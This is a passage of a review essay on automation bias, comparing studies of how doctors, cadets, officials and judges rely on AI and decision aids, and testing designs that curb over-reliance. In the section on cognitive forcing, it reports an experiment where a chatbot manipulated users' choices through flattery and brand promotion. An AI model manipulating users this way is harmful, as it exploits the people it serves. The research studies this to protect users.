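A week before the greenhouse-gas task, 1,230 of the participants answered a survey about AI and automation. Those with more favourable attitudes accepted more wrong figures and were less accurate, even after Beck and colleagues controlled for age, sex and time spent. Sceptics caught more errors but also rejected more correct figures.

Beck and colleagues call these attitudes the strongest predictor of performance, but the task's design favoured sceptics. Four of the seven scored figures were wrong, so a participant who rejected every figure would have scored 57%, and one who accepted every figure would have scored 43%. If only one figure in ten had been wrong, those scores would have been 10% and 90%. The study therefore gives an employer little reason to choose sceptics to review an accurate system.

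Seeing a tool make mistakes early on may not make people more careful with it. Beck and colleagues made the first three figures in a greenhouse-gas task either all correct or all wrong, and found no real difference in how people handled the other seven. They also cite a 2021 experiment in which people who saw a system's strengths before its weaknesses relied on it more and made more errors. The results may differ because people in the greenhouse-gas task had to spot the early errors themselves, and anyone who missed them would not have formed a bad impression.

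*Bayesian reasoning for overcoming over-reliance in AI-assisted decision making*, by Mikhaylova, Turchi and colleagues, cites experiments in which people became less confident when a system was unreliable or expressed less certainty, but kept following its suggestions as much as before. In another experiment it cites, people's confidence in their own decisions moved closer to the confidence the AI expressed. If this is common, a confident but wrong system can remove the doubt that would have led someone to check it.

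### Base rates and double counting

People can pay attention and make an effort but still misread what a recommendation implies. Mikhaylova and colleagues suggest that much over-reliance is a form of base-rate neglect, which means ignoring how common something is when weighing the evidence in a particular case.

Suppose that H is the hypothesis that a benefit claim is false, and E is a flag from a fraud-detection tool. Bayes' rule gives the probability that a flagged claim is false:

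P(H|E) = recall × P(H) / [recall × P(H) + FPR × (1 − P(H))]

Here recall is the share of false claims that the tool flags, FPR (the false positive rate) is the share of honest claims that it flags, and P(H) is the base rate of false claims.

Suppose an office receives 1,000 claims, of which 20 are false, and its tool flags 90% of the false claims and 10% of the honest ones. The tool then flags 18 false claims and 98 honest ones, so only 16% of the flagged claims are false. A caseworker who ignores the 2% base rate in effect assumes that half of all claims are false, in which case 90% of the flagged claims would be false. She may refuse benefits to dozens of honest people because she confuses how often the tool catches false claims with how often its flags are right.

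Double counting means treating one piece of evidence as two. Suppose the tool flags exactly the claims where the applicant's address doesn't match his tax record. The caseworker sees the flag, opens the file, finds the mismatch and takes it as confirmation. But the flag was already based on the mismatch, so she has learned nothing new.

The effect is easiest to calculate with odds. Before the flag, the odds that a claim is false are 1 to 49. A false claim is nine times as likely to be flagged as an honest one (90% against 10%), so a flag raises the odds to 9 to 49, a probability of 16%. If she multiplies by nine again for the address, the odds become 81 to 49, a probability of 62%.

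| How the caseworker reasons about a flagged claim | Estimated chance that it is false |
|---|---|
| Uses the base rate and counts the address once | 16% |
| Uses the base rate but counts the address twice | 62% |
| Ignores the base rate | 90% |

Even a careful caseworker who reads the file herself will find it hard to avoid counting the same evidence twice if she doesn't know what information the tool used.

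Base-rate neglect can't explain every kind of over-reliance. In this office, only 2 of the 884 unflagged claims are false, or about 0.2%. A caseworker who ignored the base rate would put the chance that an unflagged claim is false at 10% and check these claims more closely than necessary. That is the opposite of an error of omission, so when problems are rare, people who miss what an aid fails to flag probably do so for some other reason, such as inattention. Mikhaylova and colleagues present a theory and a design for software rather than an experiment, so how often base-rate neglect causes over-reliance in practice is still unknown.

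Correcting for the base rate can also cause errors, because some tools report a probability that already accounts for it. If the fraud tool reported 16% and the caseworker lowered that figure because fraud is rare, she would count the base rate twice and probably trust the tool too little.

### Conflicting results on time, workload and expertise

People may rely more on an aid when they are in a hurry. Beck and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment in which an AI's suggestions anchored people's judgements more strongly when time was limited. In their own study, the time participants spent on the greenhouse-gas task had almost no correlation with their accuracy. But in the regression, slower participants were more accurate and missed fewer errors, although they also rejected more correct figures. These results provide little evidence about the effect of a deadline, because participants weren't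 rushed and the slower ones might have been either careful or confused.

Even if time pressure does increase reliance, the added reliance isn't necessarily a mistake. When people have less time, a check has to prevent more harm to be worth making. A nurse with one patient can check every computed dose against the chart, but a nurse with ten may do better to check only the doses of the most dangerous drugs.

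The evidence on workload is also mixed. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that complacency appears when people have several tasks competing for their attention. Yet in Skitka's simulation, the students who found the task easier made more errors of commission. One explanation is that these students found the task easier because they didn't check the gauges. If so, the result doesn't count against the idea that a heavy workload causes complacency.

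The evidence is mixed on whether people rely on an aid more when a task is harder. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) supports the view that they do, noting that most of the studies in which it found automation bias involved predicting an outcome, which is difficult. But Beck and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which people disagreed with the AI more on complex or uncertain tasks. Difficulty can make people doubt themselves or the machine, and it isn't clear what determines which.

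Researchers disagree most about the effect of expertise. Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency and automation bias in both novices and experts. In the 2025 survey, nine studies found automation bias and four did not. All four tested experts on tasks that suited them, while five of the nine used paid online workers who had no knowledge of the task or stake in it. The survey suggests that much of the bias in earlier experiments may have come from participants who had no reason to review the recommendations properly.

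That may be right, but experts also know more, so they can recognise bad advice that a layperson would miss. These studies can't separate motivation from knowledge. The bonus failed in the greenhouse-gas experiment, which is slight evidence that motivation matters less than the survey suggests.

Experience may also affect the two kinds of error differently. A radiologist who has read thousands of scans can more easily see that a suggestion is wrong, which should protect her from errors of commission. But a pilot who has flown for years with a reliable system has had more time to learn that she needn't watch it, so she may be more prone to errors of omission. An average over both kinds of error could then show no effect of experience.

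Skitka found something similar when she tried training. Students who were told about the two kinds of error and how to avoid them followed an average of 2.59 of six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 for students who had learned only that they could check the aid. The training had no effect on errors of omission. Knowing about a bias may help people question an instruction in front of them, but it doesn't alert them to an event that the aid never announced. Parasuraman and Manzey's conclusion that training can't prevent automation bias therefore seems too strong for errors of commission, at least among students in a short session.

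### Fluent answers from language models

A misspelt word or an impossible number prompts a reader to check. Language models write fluently even when they are wrong, so their answers often lack these warnings. Beck and colleagues planted errors based on mistakes that language models had made when extracting emissions data. Their participants were much better at catching a mistyped digit than a misapplied rule. If models make fewer surface mistakes as they improve, a growing share of the remaining errors will be the kind that reviewers are worst at finding.

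A lack of knowledge can also lead people to reject a correct answer. One of the figures was right, but participants could tell only if they knew the difference between two ways of accounting for emissions from purchased electricity. Just 21% judged the figure correctly.

Models' explanations can make over-trust worse. Mark Steyvers and colleagues reported in 2025 that people overestimated the accuracy of language models' answers when they saw the models' default explanations. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. Length is a much poorer guide to a model's accuracy than to a person's. A person who can explain an answer at length usually knows the subject, but a language model can produce a long explanation for a wrong answer as easily as for a right one. Beck and colleagues also cite a 2024 experiment in which misleading explanations reduced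 people's performance even when the AI's advice was correct.

Checking a language model's answer can also take more effort than checking a cockpit instruction. The students in Skitka's simulation could check instructions against accurate gauges on the same screen. Someone checking a model's summary of a report has to open the report, find the relevant passage and read it, which may take nearly as long as writing the summary. Checking will also seem less worthwhile when the summary reads well.

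The effects may last after people stop using the model. Beck and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which people did better on a task with generative AI, but were less motivated and more bored when they went back to working alone. Bored reviewers might well check less, though this finding is about motivation rather than checking.

Di Santi and Florida cite an experiment in which people who had seen biased AI recommendations repeated the bias in later judgements made without AI help. This repeated bias would be hard to detect with the usual measures of reliance. If a caseworker has absorbed a tool's mistake, her own first answer will match its wrong recommendation, and Schemmer and colleagues' measure leaves out such shared errors.

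## What experiments with doctors, soldiers and officials found

Many experiments on automation bias have used students and online workers, who lose little by accepting a wrong answer. Doctors, soldiers and officials might be more careful with a decision aid, because they know their own work better and their mistakes can harm other people. But they also have more cases to get through, and some have spent years using systems that are usually right.

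### Pathologists and radiologists

In the experiment in *Stuck on Suggestions*, 28 specialists, 25 of them pathologists, looked at 20 images of tissue and estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each. Two weeks later they repeated the task with an AI's estimate on the screen. About half of the AI's estimates were highly accurate and the rest contained substantial errors. The researchers counted an answer as correct if it was on the same side of 25% as the true percentage, because one method of DNA sequencing requires that share of tumour cells.

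In 67 of the 560 answers with the AI, specialists crossed the 25% line to agree with it. They corrected a mistake in 29 of these and abandoned a right answer in 38, so by this measure the AI did slightly more harm than good. Yet the estimates came closer to the truth on average. Without a time limit, the average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points. Both results can be true because a specialist who moves from 60% to 45% when the truth is 40% has improved her estimate without crossing the line.

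The researchers divided 38 by 560 and reported an automation bias rate of 7%, similar to the 6 to 11% that a 2012 review found in other branches of medicine. This rate depends heavily on how often the AI is wrong, because people can only adopt mistakes that the AI makes. It may also include changes that the AI didn't cause. People who estimate the same image twice, two weeks apart, will sometimes give estimates on different sides of the cutoff, and no group repeated the task without the AI.

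*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which pathologists used a much more accurate AI, which was wrong in only 120 of 5,264 observations. They adopted a wrong prediction and lost accuracy in 12 observations, or 0.2% of the total, compared with 7% in the tumour-cell experiment. The rates are closer when only the AI's errors are counted. The 12 observations are 10% of the 120 in which the AI was wrong, and the 38 answers that made up the 7% are about 14% of the roughly 280 for which the other AI had substantial errors. The two groups may therefore have been about equally prone to follow a wrong prediction, with most of the difference in harm coming from the accuracy of the tools.

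Specialists made half of the tumour-cell estimates under a ten-second countdown. The countdown didn't change how often they abandoned a right answer for a wrong one (19 times with it and 19 without), but their average error in those cases rose from 19 to 28 percentage points. More experienced specialists shifted their estimates less towards the AI's.

An earlier study of radiologists found a similar effect of experience and much larger errors. For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate how suspicious mammograms were on the standard BI-RADS scale. The researchers made up suggested ratings and presented them to the radiologists as coming from an AI. In the main part of the study, 12 of 40 suggestions were wrong.

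| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Even the most experienced group was far less accurate when the suggestion was wrong. This gap overstates the harm, because Dratsch and colleagues compared accuracy with right and wrong suggestions but didn't compare either with accuracy when readers had no suggestion. Some of the gap must come from right suggestions improving accuracy. A clinic would also probably soon stop using a tool that was wrong 30% of the time.

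Later studies measured the benefit of correct advice separately from the harm of wrong advice. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, participants judged X-rays before and after they saw an AI's opinion. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right. When it was wrong, accuracy fell by 4.8 points overall and by 9.6 points among students.

A doctor can also resist an AI's wrong assessment when diagnosing a patient but follow it when planning treatment. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, radiology residents saw breast images with a wrong estimate of the patient's risk. In 19.4% of the cases they put in the correct BI-RADS category, they still changed the treatment plan to fit the wrong estimate. A supervisor who checked only the category would have missed these mistakes.

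Changing an answer after seeing the AI's isn't necessarily deference, either. When residents in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* changed a rating, they were about as likely to say the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked as to say they trusted it more than themselves. When they changed only their confidence, they mainly cited trust in the AI.

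The best evidence on real patients is the MASAI trial of breast screening in Sweden, which *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews. The trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported reading or to the standard reading by two radiologists. With the AI, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 5.0, with 44% less reading work. If they had started to overlook cancers that the AI failed to flag, more cancers should have appeared between screenings. Slightly fewer did, 1.55 per 1,000 women against 1.76, though the difference could be due to chance. Radiologists may still have followed the AI into some errors, but these didn't outweigh the cancers it helped them find.

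Routine use of AI may do harm that such a trial can't detect. Sánchez cites a colonoscopy study in which doctors working without AI found precancerous growths in 28.4% of patients before their clinics introduced it and in 22.4% afterwards. The study only compared the periods before and after, so other changes at the clinics might explain part of the fall.

### Physicians who consult language models

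*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan, run in the summer of 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half the physicians got the model's recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers had inserted serious errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

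The physicians given the flawed recommendations scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. Since only half of the cases contained errors, the gap on those cases was probably about twice as large. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* adds that about 70% of each group consulted the model, so some physicians presumably avoided the errors because they didn't look at the advice.

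Training and free choice didn't protect the physicians in this trial from bad advice. The comparison group had good advice rather than none, so some of the gap between the groups is help that the physicians with bad advice didn't get. The trial therefore doesn't show that they would have done better without the model.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* was a follow-up with ChatGPT-5.1 in which 72 trained physicians again saw wrong advice in three of six cases. Half of them also saw a rating of each recommendation's likely accuracy, and this group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half. So at least part of the problem was that physicians couldn't tell which recommendations to doubt.

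Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, used a model's own mistakes rather than the harsh test of planting errors in half the cases. They built an assistant called CORA, which looks up medical guidelines, textbooks and case reports, then answers with citations. Forty-six physicians in dermatology from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, saw CORA's answers and sources, and could then change their own answers.

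Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Only one of the 46 physicians did worse with CORA than without it. The published counts also allow the 736 decisions to be sorted by who was right at the start:

| First answer | CORA's answer | Decisions | Right final answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 473 | 467 |
| Right | Wrong | 48 | 31 |
| Wrong | Right | 171 | 110 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 44 | 0 |
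| Total | | 736 | 608 |

When CORA's advice was wrong, the physicians abandoned 17 of their 48 right answers, an over-reliance rate of 35%. When its advice was right, they kept 61 of their 171 wrong answers, an under-reliance rate of 36%. The rates are almost the same, but under-reliance led to more than three times as many wrong answers because CORA was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5%. Physicians who copied it every time would have done better than those who used their judgement.

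CORA's citations seem to have affected both kinds of error. When physicians judged that at least one source supported CORA's answer, they adopted right advice in 77% of the cases where they had been wrong, compared with 34% when they saw no support. But they also abandoned a right answer for a wrong one in 15 of 23 cases, compared with 2 of 25 when they saw no support. The citations may not have caused all of this, because physicians who already found CORA's answer convincing may have been readier to see support for it, even though Chanda and colleagues told them to judge the answer and the source separately.

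*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial in which under-reliance was more striking. Physicians who could use GPT-4 scored 76% on written cases, and those with only their usual resources scored 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Physicians rejecting good advice may not explain the whole 16-point gap between GPT-4 alone and physicians who could use it. The researchers wrote the prompts when they tested GPT-4 alone, and a physician who asks a vague question may get a worse answer.

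Sánchez concludes that AI helps doctors find things in images but doesn't help them with open-ended diagnosis. His evidence on diagnosis is this one trial, and later trials don't fit his conclusion. *AI Consilium* (2026), a benchmark for medical second opinions from language models, summarises two of them. In a 2025 trial on patient care, physicians with GPT-4 scored higher than those without it but took longer. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues showed physicians the AI's opinion either before or after the physicians formed their own, and both groups did better than physicians with conventional resources. Physicians with an AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone in either trial.

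### West Point cadets and the general public

Military history has examples of both kinds of error. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) recall in *What is Human in Judgment?* that in 1988 the crew of the warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner after rejecting their combat system's correct identification of it as civilian. In 2003, two accidents with Patriot missiles killed three people. The missiles' automated identification system failed, and the crews usually left the automatic settings on.

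Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants saw ten aircraft and had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of the wings and tail whether each belonged to their own side or the enemy. They then usually got a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the recommendation was right.

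People with the least knowledge and experience of AI had a 20% chance of changing their answer after AI advice. This rose to 25% for people in the middle and fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this pattern as a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know. But they counted every changed answer, whether the advice was right or wrong, so the peak in the middle may include good decisions as well as bad ones. People changed their answers most often when the advice came from a human analyst who was said to have had extensive training, rather than from an AI.

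Kahn and colleagues then gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and compared them with 702 people from the earlier sample who were 25 or younger and had been to university. They looked only at the easier rounds, in which participants could check the AI's recommendation against the picture. The cadets changed their answer to follow wrong advice in 3.9% of rounds, and the comparison group did so in 9.0%. When the AI's advice was wrong, the adjusted chance of following it was 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the comparison group.

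The cadets started out much better at the task, getting 77% of the practice rounds right, while the public got 52%, about what guessing would produce. A person who is only guessing loses nothing by following advice that might be right. Kahn and colleagues still found a difference after controlling for practice scores, which is somewhat reassuring, but five practice rounds are a rough measure of skill. The cadets also answered three years later than the public, when AI was more familiar, and all came from one American academy.

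Kahn and colleagues credit military education with some of the difference. Consistent with this explanation, the cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when told the adviser had been extensively tested as when told it was still being tested, while the public changed theirs at nearly the same rate in both cases. But the study can't separate the effect of West Point's teaching from that of its admissions.

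They also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds. This figure may overstate under-reliance, because it seems to count a cadet as rejecting correct advice even if she identified a plane correctly, got the same answer from the AI and kept her own. Each cadet had five easier rounds, and four of the nine versions of the task included AI advice, so the 236 cadets should have had about 524 easier rounds with advice. The reported percentages are out of 516, which suggests that the total includes nearly all of those rounds.

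### Dutch civil servants

In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc reported three experiments in the Netherlands. Participants imagined that they worked for a school and had to decide which teacher's contract not to renew. They saw a prediction of how well each teacher would perform and other evidence that cast doubt on it. The researchers told some participants that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert.

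In two experiments, with 605 and 904 members of the public, people didn't follow the algorithm more often than they followed the expert. A third experiment with 1,345 civil servants had the same result. This is evidence against automation bias if the term means giving special weight to a computer. The comparison is a good test of whether people defer to machines in particular, but it would also have shown no difference if people trusted both sources too much. The experiments therefore don't show that Dutch officials weigh advice well.

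Alon-Barkat and Busuioc also looked for "selective adherence", or following advice mainly when it fits a stereotype. In their second experiment, members of the public were more likely to accept an unfavourable prediction about a teacher if the teacher belonged to an ethnic minority that many Dutch people stereotype negatively. It made no difference whether an algorithm or a person had made the prediction. This problem would not be visible in overall rates of agreement with the predictions.

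The civil servants showed no such pattern. They took part shortly after the childcare benefits scandal, in which the Dutch tax authority had falsely accused thousands of parents of fraud, partly by using a discriminatory risk-scoring algorithm. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. Officials may also have learned from it how to give a good answer in such a survey, which wouldn't necessarily change how they handle a real file.

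### Child-welfare screeners in Pennsylvania

In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova used a software fault at the child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, to study how officials handle wrong scores at work. When someone reports a concern about a child, a call screener decides whether the county should investigate. Since 2016, screeners have seen a score from 1 to 20 that estimates the child's risk of later being removed from home.

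For some time the software miscalculated some inputs, so the screeners saw wrong scores for some families. The researchers later worked out the correct scores. The screeners had changed their decisions in response to the tool, but they were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to overrule it.

The screeners had heard the caller's allegations and could look up the family's records. A low score beside a report of serious injury would have seemed odd even to someone who didn't know about the fault. The study is especially valuable because the errors were real and the screeners weren't in an experiment. However, a score counts as "wrong" here if it differed from the one the tool should have shown, so a screener who went against a miscalculated score may still have been wrong about the child.

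Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues (2022) later compared the screeners' decisions with those the tool alone would have produced. The gap between the shares of Black and white children referred for investigation was 20 percentage points under the tool and 9 under the screeners. The screeners said they looked at the whole situation and adjusted for factors the tool couldn't capture. The smaller gap is fairer in one sense, but it doesn't show that the screeners chose the right families to investigate.

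### Judges and risk scores

Judges in many American courts see a score that estimates how likely a defendant is to miss a court date or commit another crime. In 2011 Kentucky required its judges to consider such a score when they set bail. Megan Stevenson found in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) that the law led to only a small increase in releases, which faded as judges returned to their old habits. Alex Albright found in *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019) that Kentucky judges more often overruled a lenient recommendation for Black defendants than for white defendants with similar scores. This resembles the selective adherence in the Dutch experiment, but the Kentucky judges were deciding real cases.

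Overruling a score is harmless if the judge knows something the score omits. Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang tested this in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), using bail decisions in an American city. When judges overruled the algorithm, 90% of them did worse than it, and most of that group did no better than random. The other 10% improved on the algorithm. They seemed to make more use of relevant information the algorithm lacked and to react less to dramatic recent events.

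In a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge saw an algorithm's risk assessment in some cases but not in others. Eli Ben-Michael, Kosuke Imai and colleagues found in *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?* (2025) that the assessment didn't significantly improve the judge's decisions on cash bail, and that following it automatically would have made them worse. The trial covered only one county, but it suggests that departing from a score isn't always a mistake.

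A judge may also have a different goal from the people who built the score. Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac studied felony sentencing in Virginia in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2024). Judges gave longer sentences to people with higher scores and shorter ones to people with lower scores, but they made exceptions for young defendants. Young people get higher risk scores because they reoffend more often, but judges have traditionally considered them less to blame. Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that the scores reduced reoffending. Someone who cares only about predicting crime would say the judges relied on the scores too little, but the judges may have been right if punishment should depend partly on blame.

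### Why the results differ

The child-welfare screeners and the best bail judges had information that their tools lacked. The officials who reconsidered Idaho's disability budgets, and raised 62% of them, could also consult documents about the person. By contrast, the dermatologists and CORA were given the same written question, so a physician who disagreed with CORA, which was more accurate, had only her own knowledge to rely on.

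An experiment with professional radiologists supports this explanation. Nikhil Agarwal, Alex Moehring, Pranav Rajpurkar and Tobias Salz reported in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023) that seeing a patient's clinical history made radiologists more accurate, but seeing an AI's prediction did not, on average. The radiologists gave the prediction too little weight and treated it as if it were independent of what they could see in the image. A later fact-checking study by Agarwal, Moehring and Alexander Wolitzky also found that people gave AI predictions too little weight.

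Some errors are also easier to see than others. The cadets could compare an aircraft's wings with a chart on the screen, and they rarely followed wrong advice. A pathologist can't count thousands of cells by eye, and specialists often disagree about the percentage of tumour cells. The language-model trials used plausible errors that physicians could recognise only if they already knew a good deal about the condition. The type of work may therefore matter more than the profession.

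The obstacles and risks people face when they overrule the aid also vary. In most experiments there are none, but the Allegheny screeners sometimes had to ask a supervisor. That makes their result impressive, though the need for approval may still have stopped them from correcting some scores. A judge who releases a man with a high score may be blamed in the newspapers if he commits a crime, but if she jails a man with a low score, nobody will find out whether he would have caused trouble. She therefore has a reason to follow high scores and overrule low ones, whatever she thinks of the tool's accuracy.

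### Over-reliance and under-reliance compared

Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023 in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024). Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together. The results below are in standard deviations, which let the researchers compare different tasks. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one.

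| Comparison | Average difference |
|---|---|
| People with AI, against people alone | +0.64 |
| People with AI, against the better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| The same, where the AI alone was better | −0.54 |
| The same, where people alone were better | +0.46 |

People usually did better with an AI than without one, but not as well as whichever was better alone, the person or the AI. The last two rows help explain why. When people with an AI did worse than the AI alone, departing from its answers must have done more harm than good. Overall, they relied on it too little, though they may also have relied on it too much in many individual cases. When people were better than the AI to begin with, they were on average able to accept its good advice and reject enough of the bad to benefit.

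The average hides large differences between experiments. Most of them tested decisions rather than creative work, where combinations did better, and most took place before physicians began to consult chatbots. The newer medical trials nevertheless had similar results. Physicians with CORA gained nearly 12 percentage points but still scored about 5 points below CORA alone, and physicians with GPT-4 in the trial by Goh and colleagues scored 16 points below the model alone.

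Automation bias is therefore real, but it does not appear everywhere people use computers. In nearly every medical study that tested wrong advice, it misled some participants, including experienced specialists and physicians trained to evaluate AI. The cadets followed wrong advice much less often, and Dutch civil servants gave an algorithm no more weight than a human expert. The Allegheny screeners were less likely to follow wrong scores than right ones, and many of the Kentucky judges gave the scores they received little weight.

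Under-reliance is the larger problem when the aid is more accurate than the person using it and that person has no important information the aid lacks. This was true of the dermatology questions, the GPT-4 cases and most of the judges Angelova and colleagues studied. Over-reliance is the larger problem when the person would usually have been right without the aid, as with the planted errors in the Pakistani trial, or when following a wrong recommendation is much more harmful than ignoring a good one.

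In the dermatology study, physicians would have gained about 8 percentage points of accuracy by accepting all of CORA's right advice and about 2 by resisting all of its wrong advice. That calculation treats every mistake as equally serious. The physicians lost 61 right answers through under-reliance and 17 through over-reliance. If abandoning a correct diagnosis harmed patients four times as much as failing to correct a wrong one, over-reliance would have done more harm even in this study.

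## Screen and task designs that reduce over-reliance

A designer can change when a recommendation appears, what appears next to it and what a person must do before accepting it. These changes don't reliably help. Of the 22 experiments Raees and Papangelis reviewed, seven found that an intervention made people better at following right advice and rejecting wrong advice, five found that it made them worse, and six found no clear effect. One reason may be that each design addresses only one cause of over-reliance. Another is that anything that makes people doubt bad advice can also make them doubt good advice.

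### Cognitive forcing

Cognitive forcing means designing a task so that people have to think before they can accept a recommendation. The idea comes from medicine, where doctors use a checklist or pause before making a final diagnosis. It is meant to counter inattention, especially the habit of accepting whatever a usually reliable aid recommends.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three forcing designs with 199 online workers. They looked at photographs of meals, picked out the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a substitute for it. A simulated AI made suggestions, a quarter of which were wrong. In the first forcing design, people decided before seeing the suggestion and could then revise their answer. In the second, they waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, and in the third, they had to click a button to see it. Two ordinary designs showed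 the suggestion and an explanation immediately.

| Picking out the ingredient | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right answers where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Wrong suggestions followed | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing reduced over-reliance but didn't make people more accurate overall. They did better when the AI was wrong, so they must have done slightly worse when it was right. The table implies that their accuracy on meals the AI got right was about 67% with forcing and 72% without it. That trade-off is worthwhile only if following a wrong suggestion does more harm than ignoring a right one. Even with forcing, people were much less accurate on the meals the AI got wrong than people who had no AI.

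The three forcing designs didn't differ significantly from one another, so the quickest one may be the best choice. A 30-second wait would add half an hour a day for a caseworker with 60 files. Deciding first takes as long as making the decision, while clicking a button takes a second. But the button doesn't help someone who clicks it every time without thinking.

Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex but didn't trust or like them significantly less. Participants who liked and trusted a system more tended to do worse when it was wrong. An agency that chooses software by staff preference could therefore pick the version that misleads staff most.

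Buçinca and colleagues also warn that forcing mainly helps people who enjoy hard thinking. This was true when participants chose the best substitute, but the difference was small when they had to pick out the ingredient and the AI was wrong. On that task, people who enjoy hard thinking improved from 8% to 29%, and the others improved from 9% to 26%.

Later tests have been less encouraging. In *AI Watchdog* (2026), 150 people talked to a chatbot that tried to manipulate their choices, for example by flattering them or promoting a brand. Without protection, they followed 71.7% of its recommendations. A dismissible warning at the moment of manipulation reduced this to 53.7%. When people also had to write a reply to the warning, the figure was 63.0%, which was not significantly different from either no protection or the plain warning. Writing a reply therefore had no detectable benefit, though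 the experiment doesn't show that it did harm. A manipulative chatbot is also a different problem from a tool that simply makes mistakes.

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, had 214 people review an AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained errors. Some people first answered questions about what the plan assumed, some about what would happen if a step changed, and some both. The abstract says the questions about assumptions reduced over-reliance most effectively. But the only significant difference was between those questions and the what-if questions, and neither kind differed significantly from having no questions.

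A second analysis, which adjusted for differences between participants, found that people who answered the questions about assumptions were *less* accurate than people who had no questions. The order of all four groups is the exact reverse of the order in the raw results, and the tasks with errors appear easier instead of harder. Someone may have coded right answers as wrong ones in this analysis, in which case it would support using the questions. Until somebody resolves this, the study is weak evidence for either view.

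*Who Does What?* (2026) cites research on made-up answers from language models as evidence that forcing people to take an extra step can worsen automation bias, and mentions physicians who grow tired of alerts. But *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites a study in which questions that prompted people to reason about a model's answer made them better at spotting flawed claims. Forcing probably works best when the extra step sends people to the evidence, because a box they can fill in without opening the file adds work with little benefit.

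### Explanations that make checking cheaper

Early experiments often found that explaining a recommendation made people more likely to accept it, whether it was right or wrong. Explanations are supposed to help people notice bad reasoning, but Buçinca and colleagues suggest that people treat the presence of an explanation as a sign that the system is competent instead of working through each one. *Is That Clear?* also cites a finding that explanations and sources make people less willing to ask follow-up questions.

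Helena Vasconcelos and her colleagues proposed that people ignore explanations when reading them is as much work as doing the task. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023) describes how they tested this with online workers and mazes. Workers saw an AI's choice of exit, and some also got an explanation. Turn-by-turn directions didn't reduce over-reliance on the AI at any level of difficulty, because following them took as much effort as solving the maze. A highlighted route that visibly ran through a wall reduced over-reliance, particularly on the hardest mazes, and changing the route's colour at the wall reduced it further. Explanations made no difference on easy mazes, because people could solve those themselves.

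The same reasoning applies to a benefits office. Suppose checking a payment saves three minutes on average by preventing errors. If the caseworker needs ten minutes to recalculate the payment, she is better off not checking, and a page of formulas that takes ten minutes to read doesn't change that. But if the screen shows the income figure beside the payslip it came from, a check may take one minute and become worthwhile.

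Vasconcelos's team also found that a bonus for correct solutions reduced over-reliance. However, in the greenhouse-gas experiment by Beck and colleagues, a bonus paid only to the most accurate tenth of participants had no meaningful effect.

Some designers have tried to combine explanations with forcing by leaving out part of the explanation, so that people have to work out the rest. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* reports two studies of this, in which 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network and 210 people corrected spelling and grammar. Partial explanations reduced over-reliance, but *AI Watchdog* cites a finding that they reduce it less than full explanations do. That fits the maze results, since partial explanations are harder to use.
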